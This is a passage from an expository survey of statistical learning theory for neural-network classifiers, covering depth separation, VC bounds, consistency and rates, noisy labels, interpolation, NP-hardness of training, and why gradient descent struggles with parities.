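$$\tau(x)=2\max(x,0)-4\max(x-\tfrac12,0).$$

(The survey prints the second coefficient as 1, which does not give a tent.) Each time $\tau$ is applied to its own output, the number of peaks doubles. Applying $\tau$ 20 times gives $2^{19}=524{,}288$ peaks and takes a network with 20 hidden layers and 40 units.

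Suppose the correct label is 1 where this function is at least $1/2$. Each peak occupies a short interval, half of it labelled 1, so a classifier that gives the whole interval one label is wrong on half of it. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 1,000 units has at most 1,001 linear pieces on a line and changes its label at most 1,001 times. It therefore misclassifies at least 49.9% of uniformly distributed inputs, while the deep network makes no errors. A shallow network needs more than a million units to match the deep one.

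Telgarsky's 2016 theorem covers networks with several layers too. For each $k$ it gives a ReLU network with $3k^3+12$ units whose average distance from every network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ ReLU units is at least $1/64$. For $k=20$, the first network has about 24,000 units and the others have up to about a million. Eldan and Shamir, also in 2016, showed that some functions need only polynomially many units in $d$ with two hidden layers but exponentially many with one.

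These targets are extreme. The 20-fold tent has a slope of about a million, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the input distributions in Eldan and Shamir's proof are rather complicated. Their upper bound shows that slowly varying targets cannot produce such a gap at moderate accuracy, because for a fixed mean-square error on the cube, a one-hidden-layer network with polynomially many units can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1.

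Depth helps less when the target is merely smooth. Mukherjee and Talukdar quote a theorem of Kohler and Langer in which networks of logarithmic depth, with on the order of $M^d$ units per layer, reach an error of order $M^{-2s}$. With $N$ units per layer, that is an error of order $N^{-2s/d}$, twice the exponent in $N^{-s/d}$. But adjacent layers of that size have on the order of $M^{2d}$ connections between them, so the error falls no faster with the number of weights. The constants are also very large, and for ten inputs and two derivatives the smallest width the theorem allows is about $1.5\times10^{11}$.

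### One unit that approximates everything

All these counts depend on the activation, and a contrived one makes them meaningless. Let $p_1,p_2,\dots$ be a list of the polynomials with rational coefficients, and define $\sigma(t)=p_j(t-2j)$ for $t$ between $2j$ and $2j+1$, with straight lines joining the pieces. Then $\sigma(x+2j)=p_j(x)$ on $[0,1]$, so by Weierstrass's theorem one unit with a suitable bias can approximate any continuous function on the interval as closely as desired.

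Maiorov and Pinkus showed in 1999 that the activation can be smooth, strictly increasing and sigmoidal. With their activation, for each $d$, a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of units can approximate every continuous function of $d$ inputs on a bounded region. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem makes such a result possible in several dimensions. By this theorem, every continuous function on the unit cube is a sum of $2d+1$ one-variable functions, each applied to a sum of one-variable functions that do not depend on the target.

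In the one-unit example, greater accuracy usually means a larger $j$, so the bias stores the information that other networks spread over many units. A network whose weights take up $B$ bits in total can produce at most $2^B$ labelings, whatever its activation. To be able to produce every labeling of ten million points, a network with 1,201 weights would therefore need more than 8,300 bits per weight, compared with 32 in single precision.

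## How much data it takes to approach the Bayes error

A large enough family of networks contains classifiers close to the Bayes classifier, but also classifiers that match every training label and are wrong almost everywhere else. A learner has only $n$ labelled examples to tell them apart. For a fixed family, the VC dimension gives a number of examples that is sufficient for every distribution. The family has to grow to approach the Bayes error, and the amount of data needed then depends on how regular $\eta$ is.

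### Some network fits any labels

Take any distinct inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with any labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and any continuous function $h$. Choose a radius $r$ smaller than half the shortest distance between two of the inputs, and let

$$\tilde h(x)=h(x)+\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_i(x)\,\big(y_i-h(x)\big),\qquad \varphi_i(x)=\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|x-x_i|}{r}\right).$$

The function $\tilde h$ is continuous, equals $y_i$ at $x_i$, and equals $h$ outside the balls of radius $r$ around the inputs. By Cybenko's theorem, some network stays within $1/4$ of $\tilde h$ everywhere, so its plug-in classifier gets all $n$ labels right.

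We can choose $h$ freely. If no single input has positive probability, we can make the total probability of the balls as small as we like by shrinking $r$. With a close enough network, the classifier then has no training errors whether $h$ is close to $\eta$ or to $1-\eta$, but its error probability is near $L^*$ in the first case and near $1-L^*$ in the second. In the running example, these values are 0.25 and 0.75.

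In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels and reached zero training error. The approximation theorems already implied that networks able to fit such labels exist, and the experiment showed that ordinary training can find them.

### Counting labellings

The classical remedy is to restrict the family. Write $\hat L(g)$ for the share of training examples that $g$ gets wrong, and suppose that $\hat L(g)$ is within $\Delta$ of the true error $L(g)$ for every $g$ in the family. The classifier $\hat g$ with the fewest training errors then satisfies

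$$L(\hat g)\le \hat L(\hat g)+\Delta\le \hat L(g_F)+\Delta\le L(g_F)+2\Delta,$$

where $g_F$ is the best member of the family. The estimation error is therefore at most $2\Delta$.

For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ between training error and true error by $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a family of $M$ classifiers, the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most $M$ times this bound. For an infinite family, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced $M$ with the largest number of different labellings the family can produce on $n$ points, because only the predicted labels matter on any given set of points.

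The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Thresholds of the form "predict 1 when $x\ge t$" have $V=1$, because no such rule labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Up to $V$ points, the number of labellings can be $2^n$. Beyond that it grows only as a power of $n$, and for $V>2$ it is at most $n^V$. Devroye and colleagues obtain

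$$P\big(L(\hat g)-L(g_F)>\varepsilon\big)\le 8\,n^V e^{-n\varepsilon^2/128}.$$

The exponential eventually outweighs the power, for every distribution of inputs and labels.

Suppose $V=10$ and we want an estimation error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The right-hand side is at most 0.05 when $n/12{,}800\ge 10\ln n+\ln 160$, which requires about 1.9 million examples. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 raises this to 8.4 million.

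These numbers are very pessimistic for most problems. Thresholds give only $n+1$ labellings, yet the bound still requires about 223,000 examples. In the running example about 200 are enough. With that many, by a normal approximation, the threshold with the fewest training errors has an excess risk above 0.1 less than 2% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the constants, which later work improved, and the rest from allowing for the worst distribution. But the dependence on $V$ and $\varepsilon$ is nearly right. Devroye and colleagues show that no method of choosing from the family can guarantee an estimation error below the order of $\sqrt{V/n}$ for all distributions, so the worst case needs on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

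Much less data is needed when the input determines the label and some member of the family has zero error. The bound then becomes $2(2n)^V2^{-n\varepsilon/2}$, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, and about 2,600 examples are enough for the same $V$, accuracy and confidence.

### Letting the network grow with the data

We can count directly how many ways a one-hidden-layer network of threshold units can label $n$ points. Each hidden unit splits the points by a hyperplane, and the output unit splits the resulting patterns once more. Baum and Haussler multiplied the possibilities and found at most $(ne)^{Nd+2N+1}$ labellings, where the exponent is the number of weights. A network with $N=100$ hidden units and $d=10$ inputs has 1,201 weights and a VC dimension between 1,000 and about 28,000. With this count, the bound requires about 316 million examples to guarantee an estimation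 error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

A network of fixed size usually has a positive approximation error, so $N$ must grow with $n$. Farago and Lugosi (1993) proved in *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers* that the network with the fewest training errors is strongly universally consistent if $N$ grows without limit but more slowly than $n/\log n$. This means that for every distribution, its error probability converges to $L^*$ with probability 1 over the training data.

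The proof treats the two errors separately. The approximation error tends to zero by the theorem that the infimum over networks is $L^*$. For the estimation error, the probability of exceeding $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$8\,(ne)^{Nd+2N+1}e^{-n\varepsilon^2/128}.$$

If $N\log n/n$ tends to zero, the exponential term dominates and these probabilities have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the estimation error then almost surely exceeds $\varepsilon$ only finitely often.

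For example, $N=\sqrt n$ satisfies the condition. But with ten inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound only falls below 0.05 at about 24 trillion examples. The theorem guarantees the limit but doesn't usefully predict the error for a dataset of ordinary size. The square root is also a poor choice of $N$ for most problems, and Devroye and colleagues suggest using the data to choose $N$ by minimizing the training error plus a penalty for size.

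If $\eta$ belongs to Barron's class, the approximation error is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{N\log n/n}$ for a fixed input dimension. The two balance when $N$ is about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so the excess risk is of order $n^{-1/4}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, report Farago and Lugosi's rate as $n^{-1/4}$. At this rate, halving the excess risk takes about 16 times as much data for any input dimension $d$, although $C_\eta$ can grow with $d$.

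Farago and Lugosi also gave an algorithm that finds the best network in time polynomial in $n$, for fixed $N$ and $d$. Its running time is exponential in $Nd$, so it is impractical even for small networks.

### Activations with infinite VC dimension

The counting argument needs a finite VC dimension, which networks with some activations do not have. With the contrived activation from the previous section, even a single unit can label any finite set of points on an interval in every possible way.

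Macintyre and Sontag found more natural-looking examples: smooth, increasing sigmoids for which two hidden units have infinite VC dimension, because tiny wiggles in the curve can encode any labelling. Devroye and colleagues give an increasing sigmoid with no wiggles, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, for which eight hidden units have infinite VC dimension. A fixed-size network of logistic units has finite VC dimension, but the known bounds are loose. For 100 logistic units and 10 inputs, Karpinski and Macintyre's upper bound is about 7.2 billion, compared with 28,000 for threshold units.

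If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every sample size and every way of choosing a classifier from the family, some distribution leaves a large estimation error. Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi (1996), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets*, prove the same for networks whose units respond to the distance from a centre. Even with some smooth, single-peaked response curves, no bound on the estimation error holds for all distributions.

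Universal consistency is still possible because it allows the necessary sample size to depend on the distribution. Lugosi and Zeger proved it in 1995 for every sigmoid by restricting the output weights instead of counting labellings. Their method minimises the average of $|f(X_i)-Y_i|$ over networks with $N$ hidden units whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most $\beta_n$. It is consistent if $N$ and $\beta_n$ grow without limit while $N\beta_n^2\log(N\beta_n)/n$ tends to zero, for example if both equal $n^{1/4}$. Because the output weights are bounded, every network in the family is close, on the training inputs, to one in a finite list, and the proof uses the size of this list instead of the number of labellings. The excess risk of the plug-in classifier is at most the excess expected absolute loss, so its error approaches the Bayes error as the expected loss approaches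 its minimum.

### No rate holds for every distribution

Universal consistency does not limit how much data a classification rule needs to get close to the Bayes error, and no rule has a limit that holds for all distributions. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every rule, every sample size $n$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distribution with Bayes error $L^*=0$ on which the rule's expected error is at least $1/2-\varepsilon$.

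To construct it, let the input be uniform on $K$ points and fix the label of each point by a coin flip. The label is a function of the input, so the Bayes error is zero. A new input differs from all $n$ training inputs with probability $(1-1/K)^n$, and the training data then contain no information about its label. Averaged over the coin flips, the error of any rule is at least

$$\tfrac12\,(1-1/K)^n,$$

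so some particular assignment of labels gives at least this error. With 100 million examples and $K=10^{10}$, it is 0.495.

This distribution depends on $n$, and with enough further examples a consistent rule would learn it. A second theorem fixes one distribution for all sample sizes. Choose any sequence $a_n$ that decreases to zero, however slowly, starting at no more than $1/16$. For every rule there is a distribution with $L^*=0$ on which the expected error is at least $a_n$ for every $n$. One permitted choice is

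$$a_n=\frac{1}{16\,(1+\ln(1+\ln n))},$$

which is 1.7% at a million examples and still 1.4% at a trillion. The proof spreads the inputs over infinitely many points whose probabilities decay so slowly that the unseen points always have substantial total probability.

In a fixed family with finite VC dimension, the estimation error has a rate that holds for all distributions, so the slowness must come from the approximation error, which can fall arbitrarily slowly as the family grows. Requiring $\eta$ to be smooth does not help by itself. Devroye and colleagues note that both theorems remain true for uniform inputs on $[0,1]$ and an infinitely differentiable $\eta$, because such a function can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. A rate requires a numerical limit on how much $\eta$ varies, and a finite sample cannot show whether $\eta$ satisfies that limit.

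### Rates for smooth regression functions

The usual limit is Hölder smoothness of order $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$ it requires $|\eta(x)-\eta(y)|\le C|x-y|^\beta$, and $\beta=2$ corresponds roughly to bounded second derivatives. Add the margin condition with exponent $\alpha$, and suppose that the inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero on a well-behaved region. Audibert and Tsybakov showed in 2007 that plug-in classifiers then achieve an expected excess risk of order

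$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

When $\alpha\beta\le d$, no rule has a better rate over all such distributions.

The exponent for $\beta\le 1$ can be derived by dividing the region into cells of width $h$ and estimating $\eta$ in each cell by the share of labels equal to 1. Because $\eta$ varies by about $h^\beta$ within a cell, the estimate has an error of about that size. Each cell contains about $nh^d$ examples, which adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The two errors are equal when $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, and the estimate then differs from $\eta$ by about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Under the margin condition, the excess over the Bayes error is about this difference raised to the power $1+\alpha$. For smoother functions, fitting a polynomial in each cell instead of an average gives the same formula.

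To halve the excess risk, the number of examples must grow by a factor of $2^{(2\beta+d)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$:

| Smoothness $\beta$ | Margin $\alpha$ | Factor for 10 inputs | Factor for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 | $5\times10^{30}$ |
| 1 | 1 | 64 | $2\times10^{15}$ |
| 2 | 0 | 128 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 67 million |
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 64 |

With 100 input variables and two derivatives of smoothness, no realistic amount of extra data halves the worst-case excess risk. Classifiers that succeed on images with thousands of pixels must benefit from some structure beyond smoothness.

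Networks can reach these rates when there is no margin condition. A deep ReLU network with $W$ nonzero weights can approximate $\eta$ with an error of order $W^{-\beta/d}$, ignoring logarithms, and the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{W/n}$. Setting the two equal gives $W=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ and a rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the formula above with $\alpha=0$. For a million examples, ten inputs and $\beta=2$, this is about 19,000 weights, ignoring constants. Ko and Huo extend this argument from smooth functions to any class that deep networks represent as efficiently as possible, measured by the number of bits needed to describe a function to a given accuracy. They also claim the optimal rate with a margin condition, but that part of the proof uses an estimation error of order $W/n$, which the margin condition alone does not provide.

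One possible further structure is that the inputs vary along a low-dimensional surface. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this assumption in *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* to reduce the effect of the input dimension on their bounds for deep classifiers. If 100 inputs vary in only ten directions, the column for 10 inputs is probably the better guide. The paper also covers training examples that depend on one another, as successive measurements often do.

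### Wrong labels in the training data

Liu and colleagues study training labels that contain mistakes, which are common when the labels come from web searches or non-experts. Suppose an annotator records a true 0 as 1 with probability $p$ and a true 1 as 0 with probability $q$, regardless of the input. The recorded label is then 1 with probability

$$\eta'(x)=p+(1-p-q)\,\eta(x).$$

If $p=q<1/2$, then $\eta'-1/2=(1-2p)(\eta-1/2)$. Since $\eta'$ and $\eta$ are always on the same side of $1/2$, the recorded labels have the same Bayes classifier as the true ones. The error of a consistent rule trained on the recorded labels still approaches $L^*$ on the true labels, but this takes more data. With $p=0.2$, $\eta'$ is 0.6 times as far from $1/2$ as $\eta$ is, and detecting the smaller difference takes roughly $1/0.36$, or 2.8, times as many examples.

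Unequal mistakes move the boundary, and more data will not move it back. In the running example with $p=0.2$ and $q=0$, $\eta'(x)=0.2+0.8x$, which crosses $1/2$ at $x=0.375$. The limiting excess risk is $0.125^2$, or about 0.016. Devroye and colleagues give a general bound for the error of the best rule for the recorded labels:

$$L^*\left(1+\frac{2|p-q|}{1-2\max(p,q)}\right).$$

In this example it allows an error of 0.417, while the actual error is 0.266.

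### Random features need fewer examples

Freezing the hidden weights lowers the estimation error. Once the $N$ features are drawn, the classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of $N$ fixed functions and a constant, so the possible classifiers have VC dimension at most $N+1$, regardless of the activation and the input dimension. In the earlier setting, the bound requires about 22 million examples for 100 random features, compared with 316 million for 100 trained threshold units on ten inputs.

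If $N$ grows without limit and $N\log n/n$ tends to zero, universal consistency follows as it did for trained networks, with probability 1 over the draws.

Rahimi and Recht's bound contains the terms $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt N$, which suggests using about as many features $N$ as examples $n$. Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco showed in 2017 that far fewer features are enough for least squares with a penalty on the output weights. With on the order of $\sqrt n\log n$ features, the excess squared error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as it is for the full kernel method. For a million examples, that is about 14,000 features, ignoring constants. Their theorem assumes that the target lies in the function space associated with the features.

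The plug-in inequality converts this into a classification rate. A mean squared gap of order $n^{-1/2}$ is a root-mean-square gap of order $n^{-1/4}$, so the excess risk is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$. Under the margin condition with $\alpha=1$, this bound improves to order $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes 8 times as much data instead of 16.

Sun, Gilbert and Tewari showed in 2018 that support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss with a penalty, can achieve a rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with far fewer features than examples when $\eta$ stays away from $1/2$. The features must come from a distribution tuned to the problem, and finding that distribution takes a lot of computation.

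### Classifiers with no training errors

All these arguments require the training error to be close to the true error. This requirement fails for many modern networks, which have so many weights that they fit every training label. In the running example, a classifier with zero training error has a true error of at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.25 however large $n$ is. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) makes the general point that capacity bounds give nothing useful for classifiers that fit noisy labels perfectly, and constructs rules that fit every label and still have consistency guarantees.

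Classifiers that fit every training label are said to interpolate the data. Four of them for the running example show how far their errors can differ as $n$ grows:

| Classifier with zero training error | Limiting error |
|---|---|
| majority vote in small cells, corrected next to each training input | 0.25 |
| straight lines joining the training points, thresholded at $1/2$ | 0.33 |
| 0 everywhere except in a narrow spike at each input labelled 1 | 0.50 |
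| opposite of the majority vote, corrected next to each training input | 0.75 |

The majority vote approaches the Bayes classifier if the cells shrink slowly enough for the number of examples in each to keep growing. In benign overfitting, the classifier also memorises the wrong training labels, but this changes its predictions only on tiny intervals. The total length of these intervals can be made smaller than any chosen tolerance, so new inputs almost never fall in them and the error barely changes.

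Joining the points with straight lines does more harm. A ReLU network with $n+1$ units can represent these lines exactly. Between neighbouring inputs with different labels, the line crosses $1/2$ at the midpoint, so each new input receives the label of its nearest neighbour, and a mislabelled example spoils the predictions halfway to its neighbours. The predicted label and the true one are nearly independent draws with the same probability $\eta(x)$, so they differ with probability about $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$, which averages $1/3$ over the interval.

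Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, study ReLU networks with two hidden layers, with at least $4dn$ units in the first and $2n$ in the second. For $d=10$ inputs and $n=1{,}000$ examples, that is 40,000 and 2,000 units. They prove that, for every training set, such an architecture contains one interpolating network whose error converges to the Bayes error and another whose error converges to the worst possible. The theorem requires that small cubes of inputs have small probability, so that the corrections that make a network fit the training points barely change its error. Some interpolating networks also learn at the optimal rate for Hölder functions with $\beta\le1$, up to logarithms, while others converge very slowly.

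Their construction is the corrected majority vote. An explicit algorithm computes the good network in time of order $d^2n^2$, although Mücke and Steinwart call it useless in practice. The result applies to any procedure that ends with zero training loss, since the good and bad networks both have zero training loss. It does not show which of them gradient descent tends to find.

Ko and Huo claim a much stronger result, that minimising the logistic loss over ReLU networks of width or depth at least $n$ gives classifiers that interpolate and are universally consistent. Their proof has a gap because it extends the map from weights to functions to a larger, compact set of weights, which would require the set of continuous functions with absolute value at most 1 to be compact. That set is not compact, since on $[0,1]$, for example, infinitely many tent functions of height 1 on separate intervals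 are all at distance 1 from each other, so no sequence of distinct ones converges.

Ko and Huo also remark that the proof uses only the fact that the loss's minimiser makes no training errors. The spiked classifier in the table shows that this is not enough. If it outputs $-1$ and $1$ at the training inputs, its hinge loss is zero, the lowest possible, but its error still tends to $1/2$. The theorem for the logistic loss may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

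Held-out examples can identify a good interpolating classifier once someone has found it. Because the candidates do not depend on these examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one regardless of its size. To choose among $M$ candidates and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best with 95% confidence, it is enough to hold out

$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{0.05}$$

examples. For the four classifiers in the table and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 4,060. The second best is 0.08 worse than the best in the limit, so for large $n$ the procedure selects the corrected majority vote. Mücke and Steinwart point out the remaining difficulty for networks trained by gradient descent: the held-out data identify the best candidate, but no theory ensures that any candidate is good.

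## Whether training finds the network that the theorem promises

Training can return a classifier no better than a coin flip even when the network family contains one that reaches the Bayes error and there is plenty of data. The excess risk is then optimisation error. No efficient algorithm finds the best small network for every dataset, unless a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory is false. Gradient descent can also fail to learn parity functions, even though a small network can compute them exactly. For some activations and training schemes, however, gradient descent provably reaches the Bayes error as the amount of data grows.

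### Finding the best small network

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with $d$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights classifies all of about $d$ training examples correctly. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. Such a method for one of these problems would lead to one for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

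The proof turns a puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide $d$ objects into two parts so that no group in a given list lies entirely in one part. Each object becomes an input coordinate. The origin gets label 1, each point with a single 1 gets label 0, and for each group the point with 1s at exactly its members gets label 1. With three objects and the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, the points 000, 110 and 011 have label 1, and 100, 010 and 001 have label 0.

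Dividing the objects into $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2\}$ solves this puzzle and gives the hidden units. The hyperplane $-x_1+3x_2-x_3=-1/2$ cuts off 100 and 001, and $3x_1-x_2+3x_3=-1/2$ cuts off 010. Neither cuts off a point with label 1. Conversely, any two hyperplanes that together cut off these three points and no point with label 1 give a solution to the puzzle. If one of them cut off the points of every object in a group, $w\cdot x$ would be below a negative threshold at each of those points. It would then also be below the threshold at their sum, which is the group's own point and has label 1. With six extra points in three extra dimensions, the output unit cannot separate the labels in any other way.

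Training is also hard for ReLU networks. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU unit on a training set is NP-hard. If a single unit can fit the data perfectly, linear programming finds it, but with two or more units the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs if the number of units can vary.

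Finding the best-fitting ReLU network is hard because it involves choosing which training examples each unit is active on and which it outputs zero on. Once those choices are fixed, the output is linear in the remaining weights, and a convex quadratic program can find the best fit. An algorithm that Raman Arora and colleagues published in 2018 tries every combination of choices. One hyperplane can split $n$ examples with $d$ inputs in roughly $n^d$ ways, so $N$ units give about $n^{dN}$ combinations, or $10^{60}$ for 1,000 examples, two inputs and ten units.

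Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, extended this search to deeper networks in which each hidden unit feeds only one other. Copying units turns any ReLU network into one of this kind that is at least as expressive. For a fixed architecture, the running time is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent grows exponentially with the number of units. Choosing the architecture is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the fewest hidden units for a two-hidden-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with one input.

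### What the worst case leaves open

Hardness theorems show that every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets. The datasets in these proofs encode hard computational problems, and there is no evidence that photographs or medical records do.

How hard training is also depends on the network. Blum and Rivest consider a version of their network whose output is the exclusive-or of the two hidden units, so the label depends on whether two linear functions have the same sign. Training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But the sign of a product of two linear functions is the sign of a quadratic polynomial. A single threshold unit that receives the inputs and all their pairwise products can therefore fit any training set that the network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

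Very wide networks are also easy to fit. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) notes that training takes polynomial time if the first layer has as many units as there are examples. One method projects the inputs onto a line on which they all differ, then adds ReLU units from left to right, each correcting the output at the next example. This removes the computational obstacle but not the statistical one, because a network with no training errors can have a true error anywhere between $L^*$ and $1-L^*$.

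Training can be hard even when an approximate answer is enough. According to Blum and Rivest, Stephen Judd showed that, for some larger networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. For a single ReLU with bounded weights and data, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest squared error in time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under a plausible hypothesis about a graph problem, no algorithm that must return a single ReLU does essentially better. An algorithm that may return any function needs time exponential only in $1/\varepsilon$. Searching a larger family of functions can therefore be much faster. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, it takes $2^{10}$ steps instead of $2^{100}$.

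### Parity

Suppose the label is a parity, the product of the inputs in some subset $S$ of $d$ independent inputs, each equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$. The Bayes error is zero, and a small ReLU network computes the label exactly. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that weights of modest size are enough.

Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which inputs belong to $S$. With 30 inputs, 40 examples are enough to determine $S$ with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

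Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose $S$ at random and used the hinge loss to train networks with $10d$ ReLU units, which is enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

The gradient explains why. Write $p_S(x)$ for the parity, $f$ for the network's output and $\nabla f$ for the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. With squared error, the only part of the expected gradient that depends on $S$ is $-\mathbf{E}[p_S(X)\nabla f(X)]$. Different parities are orthogonal, so the squared lengths of these vectors, added over all $2^d$ subsets, come to at most $G^2=\mathbf{E}|\nabla f(X)|^2$. For a random subset the squared length therefore averages at most

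$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound on the variance of the gradient for a class of classification losses that includes the hinge loss. The bound holds at any fixed weights and for every architecture, so a larger network does not help unless $G$ becomes enormous. With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that identifies $S$ is typically about $G/33{,}000$. Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ examples leaves a random error of about $G/\sqrt B$, so that part would stand out only in a batch of about a billion examples.

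### Which parities gradient descent can learn

The bound applies to the gradient at one point and does not by itself prove that training fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes this objection, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed a network on which stochastic gradient descent carries out Gaussian elimination. The formal impossibility proofs usually assume that the algorithm receives only averaged gradients with a tiny, possibly adversarial, error.

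The bound is also an average over all subsets, so it does not apply to one fixed parity, such as the product of all $d$ inputs. Shoshani and Shamir proved a bound for fixed parities when one-hidden-layer ReLU networks are trained from Gaussian weights with Gaussian noise added to each step. They used the exact gradient over the whole distribution, which amounts to unlimited data, and a loss that rewards correlation with the label. For any sufficiently large $S$, the correlation stays below $e^{-|S|/18}$ with high probability unless the number of steps or units is exponential in $|S|$. The constants are loose. With 100 units, 2,000 inputs, noise of variance 1 and 1,000 steps, the theorem requires $S$ to contain about 1,500 inputs, while training already failed in the experiments at around 30.

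Whether gradient descent learns the full parity depends heavily on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network learns it efficiently if each hidden weight starts at $-1$ or $1$ at random. The product of the numbers $w_ix_i$ then equals the parity of $x$ times a sign that depends only on $w$. The sum $w\cdot x$ determines how many of the $w_ix_i$ are $-1$, and hence their product. Each hidden unit therefore receives a number that determines the parity, whereas the parity is hard to recover from a sum with Gaussian weights. With on the order of $d^2$ clipped ReLU units, one gradient step on only the output weights is enough, so a random-feature classifier can learn the full parity. With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent on the same correlation loss does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of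 steps.

Training can learn parities of a few inputs from ordinary starting weights. If $S$ is one of the 4,060 subsets of three inputs out of 30, the variance bound allows a signal of about $G/64$, which a batch of several thousand examples can detect. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of architecture, batch size, loss and initialisation in their main experiments, at least one of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. That threshold is low, but random search would not meet it so consistently. Test error usually stayed near one half for most of the run and then dropped abruptly, although Barak and colleagues show that the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing throughout.

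Training can stall for reasons other than local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in a branching tree of multiplications and can represent every parity. They proved that if the network can represent the target, then from any imperfect setting of the weights there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Gradient descent can still get stuck near saddle points. Around a half-learned parity of $d$ inputs, the loss is flat up to order at least $d/2$. With 30 inputs, moving the weights by 0.1 would then change the loss by roughly $10^{-15}$. Furman and colleagues argue that any explanation of why networks learn practical tasks must use a property of those tasks that parities lack.

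### Targets that samples miss

The limit on learning can also come from the samples themselves, whatever the algorithm. Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that algorithms that see only function values cannot in general match the approximation rates of networks. A small example shows the idea. Divide the unit cube in ten dimensions into $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, smaller cubes with sides of length $1/4$. After a million samples, at least one small cube contains none. If its centre is $c$, the function

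$$\max\Big(0,\;\tfrac18-\sum_{i=1}^{10}|x_i-c_i|\Big)$$

is zero outside that cube and $1/8$ at $c$. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, 21 units and no weight larger than 1 computes it exactly. The function and its negative agree on every sample, so any algorithm is off by at least $1/8$ somewhere for one of them. Repeating the argument for other sample sizes shows that the largest gap falls no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$, even for targets that a tiny network represents exactly.

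Missing the bump hardly changes a classifier's error probability when inputs are spread evenly, because the bump occupies only about $3\times10^{-13}$ of the cube. The example is a warning about the largest gap, which the universal approximation theorem controls, rather than the average gap, which the plug-in inequality uses.

Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter studied the gap experimentally in the same year. They trained ReLU networks of various widths and depths on known functions and compared them with compressed sensing, which fits a few polynomial terms by convex optimisation. The trained networks did relatively poorly on smooth functions, where approximation theory predicts fast convergence, but competed well on functions with jumps. Adcock and Dexter also proved that some architecture and training procedure match compressed sensing, so the gap comes from how people usually train networks rather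 than from what networks can represent. Their tests measured the error in function values, and a network whose values are not very accurate can still be on the correct side of $1/2$.

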